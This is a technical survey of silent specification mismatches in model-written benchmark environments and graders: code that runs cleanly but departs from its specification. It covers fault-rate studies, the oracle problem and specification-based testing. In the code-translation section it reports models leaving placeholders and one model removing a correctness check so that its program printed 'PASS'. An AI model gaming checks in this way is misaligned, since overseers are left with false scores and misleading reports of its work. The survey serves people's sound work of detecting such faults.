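# Detecting Silent Specification Mismatches in LLM-Generated Evaluation Code and Benchmark Environments

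## What a silent specification mismatch is

Benchmarks for language models were once mostly lists of questions with an answer key, but many newer ones are programs. The tested model acts inside a small simulated world, where it might rebook a flight or repair a piece of software over dozens of steps, and other code scores the outcome. These programs take people a long time to build, so language models now write many of them. A *silent specification mismatch* occurs when such a program departs from the description of what it should do, yet runs without any error and returns scores that look reasonable.

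Such a benchmark has five parts. The *specification* is the statement, usually in ordinary language, of what the other parts should do. The *environment* is a program that keeps a state, accepts actions from the tested model (the "player") and returns observations. A *task* gives the player a starting state and a goal. The *grader* is the code or model that scores a finished run. The *interaction log* is the step-by-step record of a run's actions, observations, state changes and score. Some papers call it a trajectory, trace or transcript.

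*AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes a system for generating agent training data, defines an environment as a pair (S, T) of possible states and callable tools. It defines a task as an environment, an initial state, a description D and a success criterion R. The player works from D and the grader applies R, but nothing in the format makes the two agree. The survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, splits the environment further, into one function for state changes, one for observations and one for reward. A specification covers all three functions, so the code can depart from it in any of them.

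### From a short description to a running benchmark

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang et al., 2026) describes how a model produces these parts. Its 191 environments were built for training models rather than ranking them, but they have the same parts a benchmark needs, and a model wrote nearly all of those parts. The model starts with an existing task and infers a short description of the world where that task could take place, then uses the description to plan the state, the rules and a list of tools. It writes the state as the attributes of a Python class and each tool as a method, and a script merges the fragments into one file.

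Next, the model creates scenarios by filling the environment with initial data, inventing a task that fits the data, breaking the task into a checklist, and writing one small function per checklist item. Each function inspects the final state and returns true or false. The score is the share of functions that return true.

Most of these steps restate an earlier one in a new form. A restatement can drop or change a condition and still be valid Python. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), a pipeline for command-line tasks, tries to limit this drift by having every stage read from a shared log directory. It writes the instruction, the environment, a solution and the grader, in that order. Such a solution can serve as a *reference solution*, an answer or action sequence that its writers know to be correct and that a sound grader must therefore accept.

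### The harvest example

Consider a small game. A player harvests units from a stock over ten turns, and the score is the total harvest. The specification contains one rule: a player may take at most 10 units a turn, and the game refuses a larger request, so that the player gets nothing that turn. The stock never runs out. A model turns the rule into this line:

`granted = min(request, 10)`

The line enforces the limit, in the sense that nobody ever receives more than 10 units. But it trims a large request where the rule refuses it. A faithful version would be `granted = request if request <= 10 else 0`. The two versions give these scores:

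| Request each turn | Score under the rule | Score from the code |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 for five turns, then 10 for five turns | 50 | 100 |

A player that always asks for 30 should finish with nothing, but it finishes with 100, the same as a player that followed the rule throughout. If the game is meant to test whether models respect a limit, the score no longer measures this. The player's requests are also never refused, so it has no reason to lower them, and the benchmark cannot show whether it would have learned to.

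A score of 100 does not look odd, and some tests would miss the fault. A test that requests 10 and expects 10 passes, and so does one that checks that no grant exceeds 10. To distinguish the two versions, a test must request more than the limit and expect 0.

Now suppose the player's request arrives as the text `"30"` instead of a number. Python cannot compare text with a number, so `min("30", 10)` raises an exception and the program stops. This is an *executable error*, a fault that causes a crash, an exception or a timeout when the code runs. The same line also contains a *silent mismatch*, a difference between code and specification that raises no error and yields plausible output.

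### Why running and repairing the code leaves the mismatch in place

Most pipelines generate code, run it, and return any error to a model for repair. *Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used such a loop in a benchmark where nine models wrote 90 environments for one another to solve. One model call writes a plan, and another turns the plan into code. A script then starts the program on two seeds (numbers that fix the starting instance), takes a few test actions, and checks that the observations, rewards and end-of-game flags are well formed. If the check fails, the error goes back to the call that wrote the code.

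In the harvest game, this loop would quickly fix the error caused by the text request. The exception includes the line and the two types, and a model that receives it will probably convert the text to a number. The program then grants 10 units on a request for 30, but the reward is a well-formed number, so the check passes and the loop reports no further errors.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) formally divides all possible outcomes of a run into execution failures and silent successes. The paper studies logic, constraint and planning problems that a model translates into a formal language for a solver, but its argument also applies to benchmark environments. The repair model receives an error trace after an execution failure but no feedback after a silent success, whether the program is right or wrong. In the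 paper's data, more than four-fifths of the wrong first attempts ran without an execution error.

So the faults that survive the loop are exactly those that caused no error in its runs, and a clean final run gives little information about them. A repair can even introduce such a fault. Suppose the model handles the text request by catching the exception and granting 0. The crash disappears, and a player who sends `"8"` now gets nothing, although the rule entitles it to 8 units.

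The pattern also occurs outside benchmarks. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) reports it in model-written data-analysis interfaces. Some of these interfaces never became usable, while others worked smoothly but answered a different question from the one the user had asked. Again, only reading the code revealed the error.

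Some pipelines also check meaning. After a syntax check, Song and colleagues have one model send 100 test calls to each environment while another judges whether the results match expectations, and they discard environments where fewer than 85% of the calls pass. This is an improvement, but the threshold can miss a single bad rule. Their environments have about 19 tools on average, so if the test calls are spread evenly and one tool is wrong every time, roughly five of the 100 calls fail and the environment still passes.

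### Where mismatches sit and what they do to scores

Sorting mismatches by the part of the benchmark that contains them is useful because different parts need different checks. The harvest game can have a fault in any of five parts. The table shows each fault on its own, with the rest of the game working as specified.

| Place | Fault in the harvest game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State changes | The code trims a request for 30 to 10 | A player who ignores the limit scores 100 instead of 0 |
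| Rule text shown to the player | The instructions promise to trim large requests, but the code refuses them | A player who trusts the instructions and asks for 30 scores 0 |
| Task feasibility | The goal is 120 units in ten turns | No player can succeed |
| Grader | The grader adds up requests, not grants | A player who always asks for 30 scores 300 and beats everyone who keeps the rule |
| Logging | The log lists the request as the amount granted | The score is right, but the log misleads anyone who rescores the run from it |

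The other way to sort mismatches is by effect. A *false pass* is a wrong solution that the grader accepts, and a *false fail* is a correct solution that it rejects. If the pass mark in the harvest game is 80 units, the trimmed requests produce a false pass for the player who always asks for 30. Many mismatches make a task easier or harder than its authors intended without clearly producing either error. In the extreme case, the task is impossible, so there is no correct solution for the grader to reject.

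Environment Duels documents examples in code written entirely by models. Jin and colleagues audited every instance that all nine models had failed, either with the author's hint or without it. Three of 360 instances met that criterion, and two model auditors and a manual review judged all three invalid. Two came from one environment, where the temperature rule in the text did not match the code for one type of move. In the third, the player needed deadlines to plan deliveries, but the program revealed them only after delivery. This broke the authoring instructions, which required every necessary rule to be public or discoverable before an irreversible decision. These environments had passed the execution check and a review by the model that wrote them.

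No model solved the delivery game instance without the hint, but eight of nine solved it with the hint. Environment authors in this benchmark aim for tasks that capable players fail without the hint and pass with it, so the broken instance looked like an excellent one. The auditors also found and successfully replayed a winning action sequence for each of the three instances, which shows that a task can be winnable and still be unfair under its published rules. The audit started from tasks that everybody failed, so a mismatch that makes a game easier, like the harvest line, would not have triggered it.

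Faulty rule text can be just as damaging. Vaccarino and colleagues found a case in Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate planning problems from English into a formal language. People wrote the sentence templates and a program filled them in, so the fault did not come from model-written code. In half of the problems about robots on a tiled floor, the text placed each robot at a tile with the robot's own name ("The robot is at tile robot1") and reversed every statement about which tile was above or to the right of another. The reference answers were correct. All four tested models scored zero on the 58 affected problems in the sample, although their answers faithfully translated the faulty text. No step in the pipeline checked the English, so the errors went undetected.

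Every model lost the same 58 problems, so the fault lowered all scores without changing the ranking of the compared methods. The harvest line is worse in this respect because it helps only players who break the rule, so it can change who comes first.

Feasibility faults seem to be rarer than other defects but the most likely to block a task. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found this pattern in 500 raw model-written web environments. For graders, *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a model-written test script that searched the source code for expected patterns but never ran the code. Such a script can easily pass an incorrect patch that contains the right patterns.

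*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, defines an *instruction–verifier mismatch* as a case where the verifier (its word for the grader) checks behaviour that the instruction does not specify, or rejects solutions that the instruction permits. In both cases the grader is too strict, which leads to false fails. The definition does not cover the harvest fault, where the grader adds up the units correctly but the environment gives it wrong numbers that favour the player. An instruction–verifier mismatch is therefore one kind of silent mismatch, and a search limited to it would miss faults in the state changes and most false passes.

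### The oracle problem

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a wrong output from a right one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a *test oracle* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of getting one. For most programs, nobody has a list of the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand is slow.

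A grader is an oracle for the player's work, so two of the survey's definitions apply to it. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, so a grader that gives false passes is unsound. An oracle is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, so a grader that gives false fails is incomplete. Barr and colleagues define both properties against a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, and they note that nobody can know this ground truth except in trivial cases.

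The problem barely applies to crashes. Barr and colleagues call a crash detector an *implicit* oracle because it needs neither a specification nor any knowledge of what the program is for. This makes the repair loop easy to automate, but it also means the loop stops once the code no longer crashes.

For a silent mismatch, the verdict has to rest on something else. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and sorted oracles by what one would point to when defending a verdict. Take one turn of the harvest game, in which the player requests 30 and receives 10:

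- The *implementation*, or tests that record what it currently does, gives 10 as the expected answer, so the output passes. An *earlier version* of the program gives the same verdict if it already contained the line.
- A *separate implementation* exposes the fault if its writer worked from the rule. If the same model wrote both programs, it may have trimmed the request twice.
- A *model's own knowledge* is an uncertain guide here, because trimming a value to a limit is a common and sensible thing for a program to do.
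- A *person* can supply a criterion for the occasion.
- The written *specification* gives 0, and the output fails.

The seventh source is crashes and malformed output, and this turn has none. Just over half of the reviewed studies use oracles that don't rely on a specification. These oracles are convenient when no specification exists, but several would accept the harvest line.

The value of a check therefore depends on how independent its expected results are of the code under test, and machine-generated benchmarks are weak on this point. When one model writes the rule, the program and the grader, their agreement may only mean that the model made the same mistake in all three. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It first checks whether model-written game engines compile and run without crashing, then compares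 each engine with about five short histories of play that another model derived from the rules. The expected results therefore don't come from the engine, but they still depend on a model's reading of the rules.

Zeng and colleagues go further and, wherever possible, take both the instruction and the grader from material that existed before the benchmark. For a task about the Lua programming language, the player receives the published specification and the grader runs the official Lua tests. This is probably the best arrangement, but no such material exists for a game newly invented by a model. The specification is then the only authority, and it can have faults. Mughal and Bilal note that a defective specification can deserve less trust than a well-tested reference implementation.

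The harvest rule has this kind of gap. If a player requests −5, both the faulty line and the faithful one grant −5, and the player loses five units. The result is absurd, but −5 is not more than 10, so the code and the specification agree. Comparing them won't reveal a mismatch until someone decides how the rule should handle negative requests.

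## How often generated code runs but does the wrong thing

Published figures for the share of generated environments with faults range from 4% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted, and only some of them counted silent mismatches separately from crashes.

### Web environments before any repair

The most detailed count is in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. A language model generated 500 small websites from short descriptions, in six domains such as shopping, banking and healthcare. Each site has 15 to 30 pages, a database and a set of tasks (6,842 tasks in all). The researchers examined the raw sites before any repair and sorted the defects into four types:

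- *Structural*: a link leads nowhere, or no path reaches a page.
- *Semantic*: a field holds an impossible value, such as "TBD" for a price.
- *Consistency*: the same item has different values on different pages.
- *Feasibility*: nobody can complete a task, because a button, form or step is missing.

The average site had 12.4 defects, 4.9 of which blocked a task. A program checked whether each task was possible by searching for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed number of steps, that met the success condition. It found one for only 48.6% of tasks. After several rounds of automated checking and repair, this rose to 94.8%, and the average number of defects per site fell to 3.3.

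These defects combined in one shopping task, where the agent had to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The product list gave the price as $24.99, but the product's own page gave $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the screen without changing the cart in the database. The site had no working route to the cart page. The task counted as complete only when the database marked the order as placed, and no button on the site could make that happen. Of these four faults, only the missing cart route would normally produce an error. The other three are silent mismatches that leave the page looking fine.

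The search program that measured feasibility also guided the repairs, so the improvement could have been an artefact. To check, the researchers wrote a second search program and replayed a sample of tasks by hand. The second program found that 46.1% of tasks were workable on raw sites and 92.9% on repaired sites. The hand replays gave 44.8% and 91.7%, so both checks support the original result. The defect count may be a little low. When the researchers labelled 80 raw sites by hand, they found 1,286 defects, or about 16 per site, although the hand labels also covered some categories outside the four types.

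Semantic defects were the most common, and feasibility defects were much rarer. Feasibility defects were the most likely to block a task, but this is close to true by definition, because the researchers recorded one when the search found no solution. When several defects could explain a blocked task, they also blamed the feasibility defect first.

A separate experiment gives better evidence of harm. The researchers put one kind of defect back into repaired sites and trained a small agent there by reinforcement learning, in which the agent adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. They compared its success rate with that of an agent trained on clean sites. Feasibility defects, which make a task impossible, caused the largest drops. Even a sensible attempt at such a task fails, so training discourages actions that would be right elsewhere. A placeholder in a product description,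 by contrast, usually leaves the task solvable and the reward correct. Faulty database updates were also harmful, because the agent could act correctly and receive no reward.

The damage also extended to three existing web benchmarks. The table gives success rates on these benchmarks, with no further training on them. The last column adds rewards for partial progress, so the middle column better isolates the effect of the repairs.

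| Benchmark | Trained on raw sites | Trained on repaired sites, reward only at the end | Trained on repaired sites, reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (subset) | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

The middle column's gain on WebArena is within the margin of error, but the other two gains are larger. If someone used the raw sites as a benchmark instead, no model could score much above 49%, and readers would probably blame the models.

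### Two fault rates for the same environments

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, reported far fewer faults. They started from a working online shop with 51 tools and had a model change it in three steps: add a capability, add shortcuts between existing data, and remove a capability. Fifty of these sequences produced 150 new versions of the shop, and five sequences in an airline booking system produced another 15 versions of that system. For each step, the model first planned the change as a graph of data and tools, which served as the specification, and then wrote the code from it.

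They found no defects in 144 of the 150 shop versions (96.0%) and 13 of the 15 airline versions (86.7%). Only two airline versions were faulty, so the difference between the domains means little.

Li and colleagues ran unit tests on every version, sorted the failures by cause, and counted a defect only when a tool was plainly broken. Typical signs were a missing import or an undefined name. They did not count failures where the tool was right and the test was wrong. One test, for example, asked for a "morning" delivery slot in a shop that offers only standard, express, weekend and holiday slots. They also did not count what they called corner cases, where the tool worked on common inputs but failed on unusual ones.

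Most of these defects are therefore executable errors. A single missing import broke 36 tests, and the shop versions had only 48 failures of this kind in total. Of the 810 failures in the shop versions, 470 were corner cases, and a version could have any number of those and still count as defect-free. In the harvest game, a request for 30 units when the limit is 10 is an unusual input, so a test that caught the faulty line might well have been counted as a corner case.

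In the paper's overall breakdown, faulty tests caused 51% of failures and real tool faults caused 10%. Its detailed counts differ, with faulty tests causing 36% of failures in the shop and 78% in the airline system. By either count, a failing test is weak evidence that an environment is faulty until someone has read the test.

The same paper also measures something much closer to silent mismatches. A model judge compared 30 of the shop versions with their graphs and scored, among other things, whether the code included everything in the planned change. It gave full marks to 47% of them and partial marks to the rest. The fault rate for this collection is therefore 4% counting broken tools and 53% counting incomplete implementations. The second figure depends on one model's judgement, and some of the omissions may be trivial, but the first figure clearly can't be used in its place.

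*Agent World Model* (2026) reports a broader count of bugs, in 100 generated environments with 1,000 tasks. Depending on which of three models wrote the code, 83%, 89% or 100% of the environments had at least one bug, with averages of 2.70, 2.11 and 3.82 bugs per environment, respectively. The model with the lowest average did not have the most bug-free environments, which is a reason to prefer bugs per environment to the share of environments affected.

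### Code that passes because it runs

The most useful study design here first removes every program that visibly fails and then examines the rest. *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) did this for code translation. Three models, each in two different pipelines, translated 30 human-written programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, which are three ways of writing code for parallel processors. In total, 999 translations produced something to check.

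The first check accepted a translation if it compiled, finished normally and printed no failure message, and 70.1% of translations passed. A model then reviewed the original program and the translation's output more closely, and accepted only 58.4% of all translations. The difference is 117 translations, which is 11.7% of the total but about one in six of those that passed the first check. The one-in-six rate is the relevant one for someone who already has code that runs.

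The original program serves as the specification in this study, so if the reviewer was right, each of the 117 is a silent mismatch. The largest group, 31 translations, contained placeholders instead of the real computation, and one of them filled the output with zeros. Another 28 gave wrong numbers. In 25 cases the check against known answers was missing or ineffective, and one of these programs printed "PASS" after the model had removed the comparison. Another 12 used the wrong parameters, such as a fixed value of 0.3 where the test supplied 0.001.

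The rate ranged from about 9% to 29% of accepted translations, depending on the model and pipeline. These figures rely on the judgment of a single reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the three translators and had written 61 of the 117 translations it rejected. The reviewer never overturned a rejection by the first check, but it was instructed to treat any printed failure as final, so this is little evidence about how often the first check failed correct translations.

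The 807,693 environments in *SWE-Universe* come from GitHub pull requests. People wrote the software, the problem descriptions and the fixes. A model set up each environment and wrote the grading script, and sometimes the tests that the script runs. A script was accepted only if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code.

The paper lists three problems that survived this check:

- Some task descriptions are ambiguous or incomplete.
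- Some environments do not fully match the stated requirements.
- Some tests do not match the task description, which can cause both false passes and false fails.

None of these necessarily stops a script from distinguishing the two versions of the code, and the paper gives no separate rate for any of them. It describes a *quality judge*, a model agent that reads the description, the environment, the tests and sometimes the known fix. The judge was right on 78.72% of examples that people had labelled. The researchers used it to compare their collection with an earlier one, SWE-rebench, and found similar quality.

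That accuracy may be enough for a rough comparison, but it is too low for estimating a small fault rate. If 10% of tasks are faulty and the judge errs equally often on faulty and sound tasks, it would flag about 27% of all tasks, and roughly seven in ten of those flags would be wrong.

*SWE-Universe* gives figures for one kind of silent mismatch, grading scripts that only search the source code for expected text. Nine models each tried to build graders for 320 pull requests. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 85.00% of them if text-searching scripts count as successes and 77.81% if they don't, so about one in 12 of its apparently working graders did not test the program's behaviour. Across the nine models, this share ranged from 4% to 12%. A model also detected the mismatches here, but the question it had to answer was fairly simple.

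### Why models repeat the same misreading

If silent mismatches were random slips, they would be easy to find by generating the code several times and looking for differences. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested how much repeated attempts differ. The study covers bug fixing in human-written Python projects rather than benchmark writing, but both tasks require a model to turn an ordinary-language description into code.

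Four models each made five attempts per task on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests. Mehta calls a task a *silent semantic failure* when a model submits a patch on all five attempts and every patch is wrong. This happened on 33 tasks for Llama 4 Maverick, 19 for GPT-5, 7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For almost every task, either all five attempts succeeded or all five failed.

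In one task, the Astropy library was converting a certain kind of array to another type when a user added it to a table. The right fix was to remove the conversion. Claude misread the task in all five of its runs, and so did GPT-5. Both models wrote coherent patches that kept the conversion and added a warning about a future change.

Mehta attributes this to the model settling on one reading of the description and implementing it each time. The wrong patches for a task do resemble one another. GPT-5's had an average semantic similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.53 for patches from unrelated tasks. This comparison somewhat favors Mehta's explanation, because any two patches for the same bug tend to touch the same code. A better comparison is with patches for tasks that a model failed less consistently, and the patches from silent failures were more alike than those too.

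Some misreadings are common to several models. Seven tasks produced silent failures in at least three of the four models, and eight were never solved by any model. Mehta calls these *interpretation traps*, because the obvious reading of the description leads away from the real fix. Another 16 tasks trapped only one model. A second model would therefore expose some misreadings but repeat others, so two models may agree on a wrong reading.

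In Mehta's tests, telling the models to state their understanding of the bug before editing changed their success rates little, from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. Telling GPT-5 to write a failing test first left its success rate almost unchanged, although the number of silently failed tasks fell from 19 to 16. These results make sense if the models misread the task. A model that misreads the harvest rule as trimming large requests will repeat the mistake in its explanation and then write a test that expects 10.

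In formal problems, the misreading is often a missing or wrong constraint. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined programs that models wrote to solve combinatorial problems, which require finding a combination of values that satisfies a set of constraints. Every pairing of model and programming approach returned some wrong answers without raising an error. In one setting, at least 83.8% of each model's wrong answers broke a constraint in the reference version. The harvest line fits this pattern loosely, because it keeps the limit but omits the penalty for exceeding it.

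More specific instructions may work better than a general request to reflect. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited programs and formal specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The faults in Claude's specifications were mostly missing constraints, and guidance reduced them from 10 to 2 per run. They came back when Claude was given another prompt to write several alternative specifications.

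Mehta also gave the models bug reports for bugs that were already fixed. All four edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. A model asked to find and repair mismatches is therefore likely to change some code that was already right.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts the main figures side by side. They have different denominators, so the percentages don't form a ranking.

| Source | What counted as a fault | Rate | Silent mismatches only? |
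|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | Any defect in a raw website | 12.4 per site | No |
| *Agent World Model* | Any bug | 83% to 100% of environments | No |
| Li and colleagues, unit tests | A broken tool | 4% of shop versions, 13% of airline versions | No, mostly crashes |
| Li and colleagues, model judge | A planned change only partly present in the code | 53% of sampled shop versions | Largely |
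| Shen and colleagues | A translation that ran but failed closer review | 17% of those that ran | Yes |
| *SWE-Universe* | A grader that only searches text | 4% to 12% of apparently working graders | Yes, but one kind |
| Mehta | Five wrong patches in five attempts | 8% to 66% of tasks | Yes, but in bug fixes |

The reported rate depends most on what counts as a fault, which is hard to settle even with a formal specification. In the Lean audit, many of the differences between two readings of a task were choices that the description left open, not errors. About half of them (73 of 142) concerned which inputs were allowed. The harvest game's request for −5 units is a similar case. An auditor who counts every such gap will report a much higher rate than one who counts only clear contradictions.

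Tests can inflate the rate in a similar way. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) ran model-written Python libraries against human-written tests that the models had never seen. In 33 of 40 modules, the tests required names that the specification did not mention. An auditor who only counted failures would mark most of these modules as wrong for not meeting a requirement that was missing from the specification. Modules with tighter specifications passed more of the tests.

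The more rules an environment has, the more likely it is to contain a fault. If a model gets each rule wrong 2% of the time, independently, an environment with five rules has a 90% chance of being free of faults, while one with 50 rules has only a 36% chance. A fault rate per environment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many rules the environments have.

Reported counts also depend on whether the code was filtered or repaired first. The figure of 12.4 defects per website is for raw output. Li and colleagues removed versions with broken tools before building the next version on top of them, so later versions started from cleaner code. Shen and colleagues took their count after up to nine repair attempts. These steps remove the faults they can detect and leave the rest, so silent mismatches make up a larger share of the faults that remain.

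No fixed multiplier converts a total into a silent rate. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* gives separate counts for each formal language. Every wrong planning problem from the hosted models ran cleanly, but only 39.1% of the wrong constraint models did, because the constraint language rejected more of the bad code. An environment written in ordinary Python has no such protection against a rule that is valid code but has the wrong meaning.

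Published benchmarks written by people also have faults, so these figures don't show that models write worse ones. Newer models would probably do better than several of those tested here. For generated programs that already run, the translation study's rate of one in six is probably the best available starting point, though a rough one. Its specifications were working programs, which leave less room for misreading than a paragraph of English. If that rate carried over and faults occurred independently, a benchmark with 12 generated environments would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one silent mismatch.

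## Writing a checkable specification and testing the code by running it

Running tests is usually the way to look for silent mismatches that takes the least effort, and the same tests can run again after every repair. Each test needs an expected result, but most specifications are paragraphs of prose, so the first step is to split the prose into claims that a program can check one at a time.

### Turning rules into claims

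*GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that suits most environments. Each claim has a starting condition, a short sequence of actions and an expected result. The tester must be able to set up the starting condition directly, and the result must be clear enough for a yes-or-no verdict. The format comes from Hoare logic, a method of reasoning about programs by stating what holds before and after a piece of code runs.

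The harvest game's specification is very short but yields several claims. The table lists the expected state and the expected observation separately because the code can get one right and the other wrong.

| Starting state | Request | Expected state | Expected observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, total 0 | 8 | Turn 2, total 8 | 8 granted |
| Turn 1, total 0 | 10 | Turn 2, total 10 | 10 granted |
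| Turn 1, total 0 | 11 | Turn 2, total 0 | 0 granted |
| Turn 4, total 30 | 30 | Turn 5, total 30 | 0 granted |
| Turn 10, total 90 | 10 | Game over, total 100 | Final score 100 |

The faulty line, `min(request, 10)`, grants 10 units to the requests for 11 and 30, so it fails on those two and passes everywhere else. Both failures violate the property that a request above 10 should receive 0 units. A program can check that property for every whole number from 11 to 1,000 in a fraction of a second, and the faulty line fails on the first number tried.

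Writing the claims also exposes gaps in the specification. The rule says that a player who requests too much gets nothing, but it doesn't specify what message the player sees, and it only implies that the refused request uses up a turn. Whoever writes the claims has to decide these points or mark them as open, as with the request for −5 units. Otherwise, a test of these points can only record what the code happens to do.

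In a bigger game, reaching the state needed to check a claim may take hours of play. Jia and colleagues avoid this by writing the state directly into the running program. For example, to check a rule about a boss fight, they place the player in the arena with the boss. They tested the method on 100 browser games that Claude Code wrote from prose specifications. Three people played each game and voted on which parts of the specification it met. In the best of three set-ups, the method agreed with their verdicts 92.2% of the time and took about seven minutes per run. An agent that had to play the game and give a verdict on every part took two hours and agreed only 58.8% of the time, largely because it struggled to reach the states where some rules apply.

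The 92.2% agreement with human players overstates how well the method finds faults. The published rates imply that the players passed about 81% of the parts, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them 81% of the time. The method never failed a part that the players had passed, but by the same calculation it missed about four in ten of the parts that they had failed. A failed claim is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but a part can pass and still have faults that none of the claims exposed. The claims may also be incomplete, because a model extracts them from the prose and can leave rules out.

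### Crashes, invariants and random play

Some checks need no knowledge of the particular game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* arranges its tests of model-written game engines in four tiers, and the first two are of this kind:

1. *Static checks.* The code compiles, imports what it needs, and has all the required methods with the right types.
2. *Random play.* The tester runs 100 random games and checks *invariants*, properties that should hold in every state. The same move in the same state must always give the same result, apart from chance events. An unfinished game must offer at least one legal move and a finished game none. Nothing may crash.
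3. *Scenarios.* The engine must reproduce the model-written histories of play mentioned earlier, which cover typical play and boundary cases such as wins, draws at the turn limit and illegal moves.
4. *Information consistency.* This tier applies to games with hidden information, such as card games. The engine receives what one player has seen and must produce a full history that would have looked the same to that player.

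The table gives the average share of tests passed on seven games held out of training, with 25 attempts per game. The small model is Qwen2.5-3B after training on this task.

| Tier | GPT-4o | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Static checks | 98.4% | 86.3% |
| Random play | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| Scenarios | 33.8% | 14.4% |
| Information consistency | 14.0% | 5.3% |

On Gin Rummy, GPT-4o's engines passed every static check and 80% of the random-play tests but none of the scenarios. Someone who stopped after random play would have thought these engines nearly finished. Some of the failures may come from errors in the scenarios, which nobody guaranteed to be correct. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones would surely score higher.

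The way the program picks its moves determines what random play can find. If the harvest game lists the numbers 0 to 10 as legal requests and the program picks from that list, it will never submit 30. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a player that deliberately submits illegal moves. The game must penalise each one immediately and keep running. For each of the paper's 26 new two-player games, a model writes only a few functions, such as those that determine which moves are legal and who has won. Fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each player sees, which leaves fewer places for a mismatch.

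Their tests also show how to check a game without knowing the right output. The tester starts two copies of a game from the same seed, makes the same moves in both, and checks that an expected relation holds between the runs. In one test, the second copy gives the opponent different hidden cards. If the first player sees any difference between the copies before the cards are revealed, the game is leaking information. The fourth tier above does not test for such leaks.

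One faulty negotiation game passed the first four of these tests because random players traded often enough for its statistics to look normal. But every possible swap left at least one side worse off, so a bot that tried to maximise its own score never traded, and its games all ended in draws. The researchers then added a test with such a bot. The harvest game instead needs a player that tries to break the rules, so it makes sense to test with both kinds.

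When a test rejects nothing, either the code has no defects of the kind it checks for or the test is too weak to detect them. In one batch of candidate games, four of the seven GameSmith tests rejected nothing, and the researchers had to plant known defects to find out which explanation was correct.

### Calibrating against games with known implementations

Another way to judge a generation pipeline is to have it write games that already have trustworthy implementations. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, needed 360 new game engines to test search algorithms. A model wrote them in C++ from Wikipedia rules, with up to 100 rounds of repair for compiler errors. These games had no reference engines, so the researchers first ran the pipeline on 38 games that did, including chess, backgammon and Liar's Dice, giving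 the model only the rules text. They then ran 10,000 simulated games, with both random and search-based players.

All 38 engines passed the checks on legal moves, termination and payoff symmetry. Each of these checks has limits:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | The engine offered the same moves as the reference in every state visited | States that play never reached, and effects that don't change the available moves |
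| Termination | Every simulated game ended within its limit, without a deadlock or crash | Whether the game ended for the right reason |
| Payoff symmetry | Switching seats favoured nobody, and payoffs stayed within their bounds | Whether the payoffs are right, since an error that treats all players alike is symmetric |

A two-player version of the faulty harvest game would pass all three because it accepts the same requests as the correct version, always ends after ten turns, and trims both players' requests in the same way. Comparing its final scores with those of a correct engine would expose the fault, but a new game has no such engine.

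The perfect result on the 38 games is good evidence that the pipeline can turn clear rules into working code, but weaker evidence about the 360 new games. A large model's training data probably contains many implementations of chess and Connect Four, but few of Achi, a Ghanaian alignment game among the 360. Even if the new games were no harder, passing all 38 is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%, which would mean about 27 faulty engines.

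### Why tests should come from the specification

Scenarios contain expected results for the particular game, so they find faults that general invariants miss. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) studied where those expected results should come from. Claude models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some edge cases. For example, one request asked for a function that limits a number to a range, but didn't mention what to do if the lower limit is above the upper one. Each function had a full list of about five rules, which the code-writing models never saw. Another model then wrote tests, given different information each time.

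In the main experiment, 30 of the 48 functions were faulty. The number caught depended heavily on what the test writer received:

| Information for the test writer | Faulty functions caught (of 30) |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with an instruction to list the expected behaviours first | 2 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
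| The request and the rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

Most of the gain came from having the rules at all. Tests written from a list of separate rules, rather than a paragraph, also caught the last three faults, all in a function that splits a sum of money. The writer who worked from the paragraph had the relevant rule but wrote no test for a case where it applied.

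The rules also reduced false alarms. On three functions with less obvious behaviour, tests written from the edge-case instruction wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. One of these functions converts a number to a spreadsheet column name. In all three attempts without the rules, the tests required column 0 to raise an error, but the reference version returns an empty string.

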